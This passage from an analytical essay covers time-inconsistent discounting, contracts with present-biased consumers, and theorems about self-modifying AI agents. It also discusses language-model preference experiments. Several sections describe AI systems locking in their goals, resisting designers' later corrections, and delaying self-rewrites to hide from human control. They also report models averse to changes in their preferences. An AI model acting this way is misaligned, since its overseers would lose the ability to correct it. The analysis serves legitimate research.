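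It is hard to see who would adopt the sum. The period-0 self moves first, and by its own weights the division into 17, 26, 34 and 43 is worse than never binding. It would have no reason to let the arbiter decide unless it already cared about fairness between selves.

### Contracts with an outside firm

*Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) models present-biased consumers who underestimate their future present bias and sign long contracts with competing firms. In the model, the firms bring consumers close to their long-run preferences without setting out to do so.

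In their three-period example, β = 1/2, δ = 1, total income is 1, there is no interest, and consuming c gives a benefit of √c. A consumer who could bind herself would take 2/3 in the first period and 1/6 in each later period. Suppose a firm offers her 8/27 in the first period. In the second period, she can choose either nothing then and 50/27 in the third, or 8/27 then and 7/81 in the third.

She expects to hold out for the 50/27, so she values this contract as highly as her own plan. In the second period, she takes the 8/27 instead. The firm never pays the large sum it promised, and it keeps about 0.32 of her income. Competition between firms then returns this profit to her, and in equilibrium she consumes 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9.

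In a longer contract she repeats the same mistake. In each period she could cut her consumption in return for a large reward later, but she puts the cut off. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that she ends up with the same consumption as a time-consistent agent who discounts by δ but underweights only the last period, by the factor β. As the contract gets longer, the last period matters less and the loss from present bias shrinks toward zero.

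If she had 3,000 units to consume over 100 periods, with the logarithmic benefits used earlier adjusted to allow for a minimum level of consumption, she would consume about 30.2 units in each of the first 99 periods and 15.1 in the last. A neutral agent would consume 30 in every period.

The firm wrote the options, the first self signed the contract, and the later selves chose among the options, so no single self chose this result. No self came to prefer it in advance either, because the consumer remains as biased as before and keeps misjudging what she will do. If she predicted her behavior correctly, she would reject the contract and ask for one without options, which would hold her to the first self's plan. The result approaches temporal neutrality only if δ is close to 1, because the long-run preferences still include any steady discounting.

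It also requires that the firm know how present-biased the consumer is and that she be unable to borrow elsewhere against the promised reward. If the firm has all the bargaining power, it exploits her mistake and leaves her worse off, by her long-run preferences, than if she had refused the contract.

Hyperbolic discounting weakens the result. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that the average loss per period still approaches zero as the contract gets longer, but the proof needs further assumptions, including a limit on how large benefits can be. By their formula, a naive consumer with the weights 1/(1 + t) and a contract of 100 periods consumes as if the periods had the weights 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 1. With logarithmic benefits and no interest, her consumption would fall from 59.4 units to 0.6, the same path as that of the beta-delta agent with β = 1/2 that never binds itself.

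When the contract covers work instead of consumption, the same kind of mistake has the opposite effect. The firm lets the agent plan to finish the whole task in the next period, but when that period comes, the agent puts part of it off again. The agent spreads the work as if it discounted by βδ in every period, so it consistently follows its short-run impatience.

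## What a self-modifying AI would keep

An AI system that can rewrite its own code can bind its later selves without any outside constraint, because it can change what they want. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would mostly use this power to preserve their goals, since a system is more likely to get what it wants if its future versions want the same thing. Two later theorems made the argument precise for agents that discount exponentially. If an agent uses any other discount curve and restarts it from each new present, the same reasoning gives the agent a motive to rewrite itself.

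### Two theorems on goal preservation

Both theorems describe an agent's goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of what the agent does and observes. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes an agent that makes two choices at each step: what to do now, and which program will make its later choices. It values a program π after a history h by

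v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′),

where u(h) is the utility of the history, a′ and π′ are the action and the next program that π selects, and γ is a constant discount factor between 0 and 1. The last term is an average over what the agent might observe after acting. Hibbard proves that this agent never replaces its program, as long as it changes only for a strict improvement and its environment can neither read nor alter the program.

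The proof is by contradiction. If a replacement were strictly better now, it would also have to be strictly better after at least one possible next observation. But the original program already picks the best option after every observation, so no replacement can beat it there. This step relies on the constant γ. The agent's present judgment about the next step differs only by the factor γ from the judgment it will make when it gets there, so the two agree.

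*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the result depends on how the agent evaluates a rewrite. Its example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its interface. The agent can replace its utility function with one that gives everything the top score by entering a certain command instead of a move.

A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it enters the command that rewrites its utility function. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present function, but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its moves. It sees no difference between entering the command and leaving it alone, so it may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also scores the future by its present function, but it foresees that the rewritten version would choose the later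 moves. That version would have no reason to win at chess, so the realistic agent leaves its utility function as it is.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by its original utility function in every situation that actually arises. Their proof does not need Hibbard's condition that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, if the new version behaves just as well.

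This is desirable only if the first utility function is good. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who later want to correct its goal. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, the agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

### Goal preservation without exponential discounting

Everitt and colleagues define total utility as a sum in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Hibbard's general framework allows any discount weights with a finite total. He uses a constant γ only when he discusses self-modification, because it keeps the equations simple.

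The broader framework includes an agent that gives full weight to a fixed number of coming steps and none to later ones, and another that cares only about the step m steps ahead. Each self counts from its own date, so the weight on any given date can change as time passes, and Hibbard's proof doesn't cover weights of this kind.

Neither paper works out what a realistic agent with such weights would do. The following derivation is an extension of their results and does not appear in either of them. Suppose the self at date 0 has the discount weights D(0), D(1), D(2) and so on. It judges any successor that will take over at date 1 by the expected value of

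D(1)u₁ + D(2)u₂ + D(3)u₃ + …,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities the successor will obtain at those dates.

A successor with frozen weights tries to maximise this sum, and it keeps to its plan because its preferences are consistent over time. No other successor can achieve a higher sum under the date-0 weights.

An unmodified successor instead maximises D(0)u₁ + D(1)u₂ + D(2)u₃ + … at date 1, and restarts the weights from D(0) at date 2. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, it will agree with the date-0 self in every environment only if D is exponential. With any other curve, it will do worse in some environments by the date-0 self's standard, and never better. So if the rewrite is free and reliable, and the agent thinks it may meet one of those environments, it will freeze its discount weights. If D is exponential, the two successors are equally good and the agent can stay unmodified,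 as Hibbard proved.

The table applies this to the agent from the Monday example. It shows what each successor would take on Tuesday, and what that is worth by Monday's weights.

| Successor | Offered 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday | Offered 21 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | takes 16, worth 8 | takes 21, worth 10.5 |
| Monday's weights, frozen | takes 30, worth 10 | takes 21, worth 10.5 |
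| Temporally neutral | takes 30, worth 10 | takes 30, worth 10 |

Judged by Monday's weights, only the frozen successor makes the best choice from both offers. The neutral one does as well with the first offer but loses half a unit with the second. So on Monday the agent has no reason to make itself neutral unless it is sure it will never get offers of the second kind.

Omohundro's claim that an AI will preserve its utility function can mean two things. The agent could keep its discount formula, such as 1/(1 + t) with t counted from the current day, or it could keep its present ranking of outcomes. An exponential discounter keeps both without modifying itself. An agent that uses any other formula with t counted from the current day has to change the formula to keep the ranking. A realistic agent would make that change, because it judges successors by its present ranking. Hibbard concluded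 that his agent would modify neither its utility function nor its temporal discount, but a hyperbolic agent would modify its discount for this reason.

The derivation assumes that the agent has foresight. An agent that is ignorant in Everitt and colleagues' sense resembles the naive agent and sees nothing to gain from freezing its weights.

### The rewrite and its clock

Miller and Yampolskiy had already proposed a rewrite of this kind for an AI that discounts by 1/(1 + t). The new weights are

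1/(1 + t + m),

where t is the distance from now, as before, and m is the number of periods since the agent made the change.

If the agent rewrites itself on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday. Receiving 16 immediately is then worth 16 × 1/2 = 8, and receiving 30 a day later is worth 30 × 1/3 = 10, so the agent waits. It assigned the same values on Monday, so its preference no longer reverses. For any given date, t falls by one and m rises by one each day, so their sum and the date's weight stay the same.

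The agent has to keep track of only one extra number, the counter, but an error in it can change the agent's choices. If the counter stuck at 0, the agent would go back to sliding discounting. If it ran fast and showed 5 on Tuesday instead of 1, the weights for Tuesday and Wednesday would be 1/6 and 1/7. The agent would then turn down 21 on Tuesday for 30 on Wednesday, which Monday's self did not want.

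The date from which the agent counts time matters too. In discussing relativity, Miller and Yampolskiy describe the weights as depending on the time since the AI's creation. Counting from creation would also make the agent consistent. But if the AI rewrote itself nine days after its creation, it would then give that day and the next two weights of 1/10, 1/11 and 1/12, while the self doing the rewriting wants them in the proportions 1, 1/2 and 1/3. That self should, by its own weights, start the count at the rewrite.

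### Changing values to influence others

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020) that an AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects to be better off as measured by its current one. They think this will mostly happen when other agents can at least partly see the change and will treat the AI better because of it. For example, an AI might make itself averse to breaking promises so that others will trust it.

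A sliding discounter has a motive to modify its own preferences even if no one else can see the change. It wants to change how its future selves behave, and it doesn't have to persuade them because it sets their preferences.

Outside pressure could still lead an agent to adopt weights it would not otherwise choose, including neutral ones. Suppose a partner will trade only with systems that can show they weigh all dates equally. In the four-period example, the period-0 self prefers its own binding plan to an equal division of the 120 units. But it would become neutral if the partner offered it 7 more units in return, because by its own biased weights, equal shares of 127 units are slightly better than its favourite division of 120.

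Rewrites of this kind can lead an agent far from where it started. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and forms an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks. To seal the alliance, both change their utility functions to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Then they meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Giving in is the better choice under their new utility functions, because the three AIs working together will make so many thumbtacks. The first AI ends up wanting to get rid of paperclips, though each change was an improvement by the values it had at the time.

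To prevent this, it could have added a condition to its first rewrite that allowed later changes only if they were also improvements by its original function. This would give the original self a veto over all later ones. However, Miller and colleagues note that such conditions can make allies less willing to trust the change. For example, a thumbtack maximiser would gain little from a partner whose next rewrite could easily remove its preference for thumbtacks.

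### Why the rewrite might come late or never

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AI with inconsistent preferences might not rewrite them, at least at first. Its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function, perhaps because they believed they had got it right. The AI may also simply dislike being altered, or see that the conflict comes from goals it doesn't want to give up. They compare this to someone who wants to marry a very charitable person but dislikes how such people neglect their families for strangers. She could end the conflict by learning not to mind the neglect, but might feel that this would change too much of who she is.

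The AI may also be able to control its successor by leaving it with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information, so that it defers to its predecessor's instructions because they came from a better-informed mind. This is risky, because the weakened successor may make poor decisions. It also fails if the successor faces more kinds of situations than the instructions can cover.

An AI under human control might also put off the rewrite to avoid revealing that it can change its own goals. Or it might be in such a hurry to claim resources in an expanding universe that even a few nanoseconds spent on the rewrite would be too long a delay. In both cases, the self that finally makes the change will count time from its own date. An earlier self would prefer an earlier starting date, but it won't get one unless it can control the later rewrite.

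Present bias can itself cause delay if the rewrite requires an immediate sacrifice. Suppose a beta-delta agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 is offered a choice every day between 16 at once and 30 the next day. Without a rewrite it always takes the 16. If it froze its weights today, it would choose the 30 every day from tomorrow onwards, so each day of delay loses it 15 − 8 = 7 by today's weights. But suppose the rewrite requires a sacrifice of 20 on the day the agent makes it. Waiting until tomorrow halves the weight of that sacrifice and so saves 10, which is more than the 7 lost. The agent therefore prefers to wait, and tomorrow it will prefer to wait again. A naive agent doesn't foresee this, so it never makes the rewrite.

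A sophisticated agent won't accept a two-day delay, which would lose 14 to save 10. It rewrites itself today if it expects tomorrow's self to put the task off, and otherwise leaves the rewrite to that self. If the rewrite takes no effort, the agent has no reason to wait. Every self would rather freeze its own weights than let a later self freeze different ones, so the agent will probably bind itself as soon as it can do so with little effort and understands what it would gain.

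### Copies that no longer agree

Suppose two systems discount by 1/(1 + t), with t in days. System A rewrites itself to freeze its weights on day 0, and system B does the same on day 9. They have the same code and evidence until A rewrites itself. The table shows the smallest payment the next day that each system, and a third copy that never rewrites itself, would accept in place of 100 today.

| | A, frozen on day 0 | B, frozen on day 9 | Never frozen |
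|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 109.1 | 150.0 | 200.0 |
| Day 100 | 101.0 | 101.1 | 200.0 |
| Day 1,000 | 100.1 | 100.1 | 200.0 |

On day 10, A would wait for 120 and B would not. Neither has made a mistake, and no argument about the facts would make them agree. Their disagreement shrinks as their frozen curves flatten, but it never disappears completely.

With other curves, the gap may close at once or suddenly become much wider. If the two systems had beta-delta weights with δ = 1, they would agree about every choice after day 9, since both would weigh all remaining dates equally. If instead each looked only ten years ahead and B froze its weights a year after A, they would agree about most of the first decade, but only B would care what happened in the eleventh year.

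Miller and Yampolskiy describe another way for copies to end up with different preferences. An AI makes a clone and sends it to another solar system at high speed. Because of relativity, less time passes for the clone than for the original, so when the clone returns, the two may want different trade-offs.

For example, suppose the AI freezes its weights at 1/(1 + t), with t in years, just before the clone leaves. The clone travels at 80 percent of the speed of light and returns after ten years by the clock at home, but six by its own. If each uses its own clock, the AI at home now gives this year and the next weights of 1/11 and 1/12, while the clone gives them 1/7 and 1/8. Offered 100 now or 112 in a year, the AI at home waits and the clone takes the 100. Two unmodified copies would have agreed at the reunion, because both would count from that moment. Two exponential discounters would also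 have agreed.

Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that a partly bound AI might manipulate its own clock, by travelling fast or staying near a black hole, to escape what its past self wanted. They conclude that, because of relativity, an AI might lack the absolute measure of elapsed time that the rewrite needs.

The rewrite needs a clock that all copies agree to use, but requiring an absolute clock seems too strong. The AI could choose the clock at home, and a copy that travels could work out what that clock shows by keeping a record of its own speed and the gravity it has passed through. But no law of physics singles out the home clock, so the self that does the rewriting would have to make one more arbitrary choice for all its successors.

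### What a forecaster would need to know

Predicting what such an AI will value in the long run requires knowing the shape of its discount curve. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if an AI's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, its preferences will almost certainly be inconsistent, because most discount curves produce inconsistent preferences. This argument is weak because a training process need not be equally likely to produce every possible curve. They also mention that an AI could acquire inconsistent preferences from humans, which is more plausible for a system that learns from human choices.

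It may be hard to infer the AI's discount curve from its behaviour. Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent that can borrow and lend at an interest rate i will treat money like an exponential discounter with δ = 1/(1 + i). At 5 percent interest, it should refuse 100 now if it can have 106 in a year, however impatient it is, because it can borrow against the 106 and have more than 100 to spend today. An observer could therefore infer its discount curve only from how it spends, because its choices between sums of money reflect the interest rate.

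The forecaster would also need the binding date, which may be the hardest thing to find out. It depends on when the system first becomes able to change its own goals, and Miller and Yampolskiy's point about concealment suggests that the system might hide when that happens.

Finally, the forecaster would need to know which of the AI's other values refer to "me" or "now", because the derivation for discount weights applies to these as well. Suppose an AI wants its operators to have whatever they wish for at present. If "at present" means when the AI is deciding, today's self cares about today's wishes and will want its successors to keep serving them after the operators have changed their minds. If the AI instead wants its operators to get, on each date, what they wish for on that date, it has no reason to lock in today's wishes. The two systems might behave identically until one of them gained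 the ability to rewrite itself.

The word "me" causes the same trouble when an AI makes copies. Suppose it cares only about the money in its own account. If it copies its code unchanged, "my account" will refer to different accounts for the original and the copy, and the two will compete. A realistic agent that thought of itself as the original would rewrite the copy to care about the original's account. It is less clear what it should do if it expects to be both.

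### A causal decision theorist that rewrites itself

Decision theorists have described a self-modifying agent whose later values likewise depend on when it made the change. The agent follows causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends the action with the best expected effects and treats everything the action cannot affect as fixed.

The standard test is Newcomb's problem. A very accurate predictor called Omega offers the agent two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should take both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is already inside them. Agents that do this nearly always find the opaque box empty.

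A causal decision theorist that hears about Newcomb's problem in advance would like its later self to take only the opaque box. The Arbital article *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* compares this to a preference reversal. Before Omega comes, the agent would pay $100 for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. Once Omega has filled the boxes and left, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away.

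Suppose the agent becomes able to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. If Omega scans its code at 8, the rewrite can affect the prediction, so the agent wants its successor to take only the opaque box and collect the million. If Omega scanned it at 6, the rewrite comes too late to affect what Omega learned, so the agent wants its successor to take both boxes, even if Omega knew in advance that the agent would rewrite itself. Similarly, the successor would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a clone made after 7, but not with one made before.

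This successor is usually called "Son-of-CDT". According to Arbital, it follows CDT about correlations formed before 7 a.m. and logical decision theory, or LDT, about those formed later. An agent that follows LDT from the start chooses as if it controlled the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent. It takes only the opaque box no matter when Omega made the scan so, much like an exponential discounter, it has nothing to fix by rewriting itself.

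The time of the rewrite works like a binding date. Arbital's *Son of CDT* says that if the successor creates further agents, they will all treat the same moment as special. Similarly, all the later selves of a bound discounter keep the weights it had on the binding date. If two identical causal decision theorists rewrote themselves, one at 7 and the other at 9, and Omega had scanned both at 8, the first would take one box and the second would take two.

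The comparison is not exact. The dividing line for Son-of-CDT depends on whether the rewrite could have influenced what the predictor knows, not on when the prediction is made. If the AI rewrites itself after being scanned at 6, a prediction made from that scan at noon still counts as early. A beta-delta agent's binding date may also soon stop affecting its choices, whereas an old scan can matter for as long as someone keeps it.

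### The dispute over Son-of-CDT

Some dispute this account of what the agent would become. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), Dweomite imagines two firm believers in CDT who hear of Newcomb's problem and decide to commit in advance to a policy for all problems like it. After some mathematics, they arrive at something very close to LDT without ever doubting CDT. Another commenter, dxu, replies that they would still take both boxes if Omega had made its prediction before they talked, even if Omega could foresee what they would decide. From this, dxu concludes that a causal decision theorist cannot repair itself.

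In the same comments, Vladimir Nesov suggests thinking of CDT as not caring about anything outside the agent's own future. As time passes, more events fall outside that future, and the agent loses parts of its values. It can stop further loss by rewriting itself, but this does not restore what it has already lost. On this reading, the causal decision theorist resembles a sliding discounter in that its values change merely because time passes, and the rewrite locks in the values it has at that moment.

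A different objection, from another forum discussion, concerns an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It can build a successor with the 7 a.m. dividing line or one that follows LDT throughout. The LDT successor would do better against predictors that scanned the AI early and would therefore produce more paperclips, so the objector concludes that the AI would build it. But the AI calculates that its choice of successor can't change whether Omega has already filled the opaque box, and that the LDT successor would leave the contents of the transparent box behind. The objector later conceded having assumed that Omega would make a new prediction about the new agent. That prediction would come after the rewrite, so both successors would take only the opaque box.

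The objection therefore fails when the prediction is already fixed, and dxu's description of the successor holds in those cases. It is less certain that every causal decision theorist would build the same successor. Some participants think the design follows from CDT itself, while others reply that the design depends on which predictors and rivals the agent expects to meet.

A warning from Carlsmith supports the second view. If a superintelligence paid people millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio, it could be rational to make oneself believe it, even though Paris would still be in France. He thinks an argument based on what an agent would turn itself into should consider only changes with robust advantages, or situations that are fair in some sense the argument specifies. The derivation for discount weights meets a condition of this kind, because it assumes that nobody rewards or punishes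 the agent for the weights it adopts. When others do so, like the partner offering 7 extra units, the agent's final weights depend on which weights they reward.

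## Whether coherence brings convergence

Systems A and B froze the same discount curve nine days apart. Each is now free of internal conflict, but they still disagree with each other. They are a small counterexample to the idea, common in discussions of advanced AI, that agents become more alike as they become more coherent. In different versions of this idea, coherent agents might come to share a way of making decisions, an attitude to time, or their values in general, and self-binding has different implications for each.

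### Form, time preference and values

Omohundro argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from John von Neumann's work in economics, in which a system has a utility function and picks the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. *The basic AI drives* (2008) adds that self-improving systems will want to clarify their goals and write them down as a utility function. Omohundro did not expect the systems to share goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, applies the argument to a system with any goal, whether its designers built it from neural networks or theorem provers.

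He argues from the expected utility theorem. As he summarises it, an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources for nothing it values. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles and never end up anywhere better by their own standards.

A sliding discounter has no such cycle at any one moment. On Monday it ranks all possible futures by the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and that ranking is orderly, as is Tuesday's. But the two rankings conflict with each other, so an agent can satisfy the theorem every day and still keep changing its plans. Omohundro allows for this in his talk, where he remarks that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational.

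Self-binding removes the conflict as he predicts, by giving all the selves one utility function. The argument about frozen weights therefore does not count against convergence in form, and self-binding is an example of it. But selves who plan around one another also behave consistently, without sharing a utility function.

Applied to time preference, the convergence claim is that coherent agents will end up discounting exponentially or not at all. If this means that consistency is enough to get them there, it is false, because any frozen weights are consistent. A narrower claim holds for discount curves that slide forward with the present, since only exponential ones are consistent. But an agent that can rewrite itself doesn't have to keep its curve sliding.

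Many bound agents become patient between neighbouring dates, and hyperbolic ones end up with nearly the same discount rate however steep their curves were. This kind of convergence comes from the shape of their original curves. Two exponential discounters with rates of 1 and 5 percent a year are both coherent from the beginning, but their rates never get any closer.

The most ambitious version of the convergence claim covers values in general. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith analyses what a person has reason to do as what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. He holds that all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances. Part of his evidence is that moral argument tends to bring people to agree. David Sobel replied in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that we have no good reason to expect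 such convergence.

Self-binding weakens Smith's position without refuting it. It shows that coherence over time, one part of rationality, does nothing to make agents' desires converge, so any convergence must come from the other parts. Smith does require more than coherence over time. His fully rational agents have all the relevant true beliefs and revise their desires until they form a unified and well-justified whole. Suppose an agent bound itself on 5 March and gives that day a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 1/2. Someone who agrees with Smith could ask it why 5 March is special. It could answer only that it rewrote itself that day, and a more unified set of desires would not give that day extra weight.

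This argument will persuade only an agent that already wants its desires to have that kind of justification. It also may not lead to neutrality between times, because a constant discount of 5 percent a year doesn't single out any date and is nearly as simple a rule as no discount.

Smith also secures agreement by counting a person's tastes among her circumstances. Two fully rational people can then agree that a wine lover should order wine and a beer lover should order beer. If discount weights are like a taste for wine, systems A and B can agree about what an agent with A's weights should do. They will still compete over how to spend a shared budget, so a forecaster learns little from this kind of agreement.

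### The pressure towards consistency

Yudkowsky regards dynamic inconsistency as always a mistake, partly because a dynamically inconsistent agent that examined itself would want to change. He discusses people who want to commit to punishing anyone who hurts them, but who would rather save themselves the effort once the harm is done. He replies that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove its later reluctance. For the same reason, a hyperbolic discounter with this ability would freeze its discount weights.

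Requiring stability under reflection rules out some agents but leaves many. An agent that froze its weights on Monday has no reason, by those weights, to change them. The same is true of an agent that froze its weights on Thursday, a neutral agent, and an agent that cares only about even-numbered dates. Each inconsistent agent reaches some stable point when it reflects, and its weights at that time determine which one.

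Other agents can apply pressure too. Ainslie, in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, describes a competitor who repeatedly buys something from an inconsistent discounter when she values it less and sells it back when she values it more. The agent from the Monday example shows how this works. Suppose that on Monday it owns a claim to 16 on Tuesday.

- On Monday, a dealer offers to swap this for a claim to 30 on Wednesday, for an immediate fee of 1. The agent values the new claim at 10 and the old one at 8, so it pays.
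- On Tuesday, the dealer offers 16 at once in return for the claim to 30, for a fee of 0.5. The agent now values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so it pays again.

The agent has its 16 back and is 1.5 poorer. The dealer can return next Monday.

It is not obvious which self made a mistake. Monday's self paid 1 for a change worth 2 to it, and Tuesday's self paid 0.5 for a change worth 1. If the selves are separate agents, the dealer traded with two customers who want different things, and Monday's self was wrong only to expect its purchase to last. A sophisticated agent would foresee the second swap and turn down the first, which protects it from the dealer. But it would still pay up to 2 for a swap that Tuesday's self could not reverse, so it still has a reason to bind itself.

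Competition among dealers also protects the agent. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, study a competitive economy whose consumers may have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, as long as they value each date's consumption separately. In equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that leaves her strictly poorer. This is because a profit like the dealer's 1.5 would attract rivals willing to make the same swaps for less, until the fees disappeared, whereas a monopolist could keep charging them. With competing dealers, the agent might still swap back and forth, but it would lose nothing.

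Yariv and Laibson's 2004 version of *Safety in Markets* allows for trading costs, and losses to dealers are then plausible only for agents that misjudge their own future behaviour. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* replaces the assumption that consumers value each date separately with a different condition, under which a consumer whose tastes change is still safe. So the threat from dealers is narrower than Ainslie's description suggests, and falls mainly on agents that misjudge their own future behaviour or have only one dealer to trade with.

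Omohundro gives a reason an AI might fix its weaknesses before any dealer appears. Competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A system that inspects its own design can look for every possible weakness, and has an incentive to remove those that take few resources to fix.

The pressure from dealers or from self-inspection stops once the agent is consistent. The agent with frozen Monday weights accepts the first swap and refuses the second, since on Tuesday it still values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10. A neutral agent does the same. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 refuses the first swap, because on Monday it values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at only 7.5. The dealer cannot trade any of them back to where they started, so he gives none of them a reason to adopt another's weights.

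### Agreement imposed by an interest rate

Agents can come to agree about money because they face the same interest rate, not because they are coherent. Miller and Yampolskiy showed that an agent that can borrow and lend at a single interest rate will discount money at that rate. All agents who face the same rate will therefore rank sums of money alike, however they weight the benefits of spending them.

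The agents also agree about small changes in what they consume. Suppose two agents each have 210 to spend over this year and next, with logarithmic benefits and an interest rate of 5 percent. One weights both years equally, and the other gives next year half the weight of this year.

| | Spends this year | Spends next year | An extra unit this year is worth | An extra unit next year is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
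| Neutral | 105 | 110.25 | 1/105 | 1/110.25 |
| Half weight on next year | 140 | 73.50 | 1/140 | 1/147 |

The agents' plans differ widely, but in both rows an extra unit this year is worth 1.05 times as much as an extra unit next year. This is because each agent has shifted its spending until its valuation matched the bank's price. An observer who offered them small trades would find no difference between them.

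With a bank, the reversal in the Monday example disappears as well. As long as the interest rate is below 87.5 percent a day, the 30 on Wednesday is worth more than the 16 on Tuesday, so the agent chooses the 30 on both Monday and Tuesday, as everyone else would. The selves still disagree about consumption, and on Tuesday the agent may borrow against the 30 to spend more than Monday's self wanted.

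This agreement is narrow. If the market interest rate rises from 5 to 20 percent, all the agents change their choices together, even though their values stay the same. When an agent pays more to borrow than it earns on its savings, its own weights still decide some of its choices. The mechanism also covers only what agents can buy and sell, so if an AI cares about something nobody trades, no market price brings its choices about that thing into line with those of other agents.

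A market also changes who owns the wealth over time. Under Barro's formula with logarithmic benefits, an agent's consumption grows at the interest rate minus its discount rate. If the interest rate is 4 percent, an agent that discounts at 2 percent consumes 2 percent more each year, and one that discounts at 5 percent consumes 1 percent less. After a century, the ratio of the first agent's consumption to the second's has grown by a factor of 20. The impatient agent has spent its wealth as it wished, without being exploited.

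Patient agents would thus come to control more of the resources, so the economy would look more patient even if no agent had changed. Frozen hyperbolic agents would also come to control more resources if they lasted long enough. When each agent's consumption is measured relative to its starting level, a bound agent with k = 1 per year at first falls behind an agent with a steady discount rate of 1 percent, but overtakes it after about 650 years.

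### Coherence and agreement in language models

Researchers can look for these patterns in actual AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated the question with the order swapped. Then they looked for a set of utilities that would account for the answers.

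Larger models gave more coherent answers. The chance that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle, like the one between Memphis, New York and Chicago, fell below 1 percent in the largest models. Larger models' ratings of gambles were also closer to the average of their ratings of the possible results. This fits Omohundro's claim about form, although these models did not become more coherent by improving themselves.

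Mazeika and colleagues compared models' utilities and found that they became more similar as the models grew larger and more coherent, even across different model families. This seems to support convergence in values, but it doesn't show that coherence causes convergence, because both could increase with scale independently. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because their developers trained them on overlapping data. If so, shared data works much like a shared interest rate, which pushes separate agents towards the same answers from outside.

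One of their experiments suggests that models can be coherent without converging on the same values. They retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, while the share of open-ended questions in which it chose its highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 percent. Its values changed considerably, but it lost only some of its tendency to act on them. A stronger test would be to train equally coherent models on very different data and check whether they still agreed.

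The values models agree on need not be impartial, either. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These preferences showed up only in the pattern across its many choices, and the model may deny them if asked directly.

Newer models do not all agree. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) told 16 models to assign tasks to workers while balancing a company's revenue against equal pay. Scores ran from 0 for full equality to 1 for full efficiency. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69, and every other model scored below 0.35. Lack of ability doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini was among the most competent models at reaching either goal when told to pursue just one.

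Mazeika and colleagues also asked each model about futures in which its preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences, as the goal-preservation theorems would predict. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show models actively resisting such changes. The result also does not show how a model would regard a change in its discounting, which a sliding discounter has reason to welcome.

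### The discount curves of language models

Mazeika and colleagues found that hyperbolic discount curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and exponential curves fitted them worse. The larger models were also more coherent, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if coherence led to exponential discounting. The researchers offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now, and they used these sums to draw its discount curve. They left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

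Fish and colleagues asked their 16 models a similar question, but had them choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. They repeated every question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials. The table gives the annual interest rate that best fits the choices of each of five models. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
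|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Steady 6% plus 50 cents for any wait | 12.0% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

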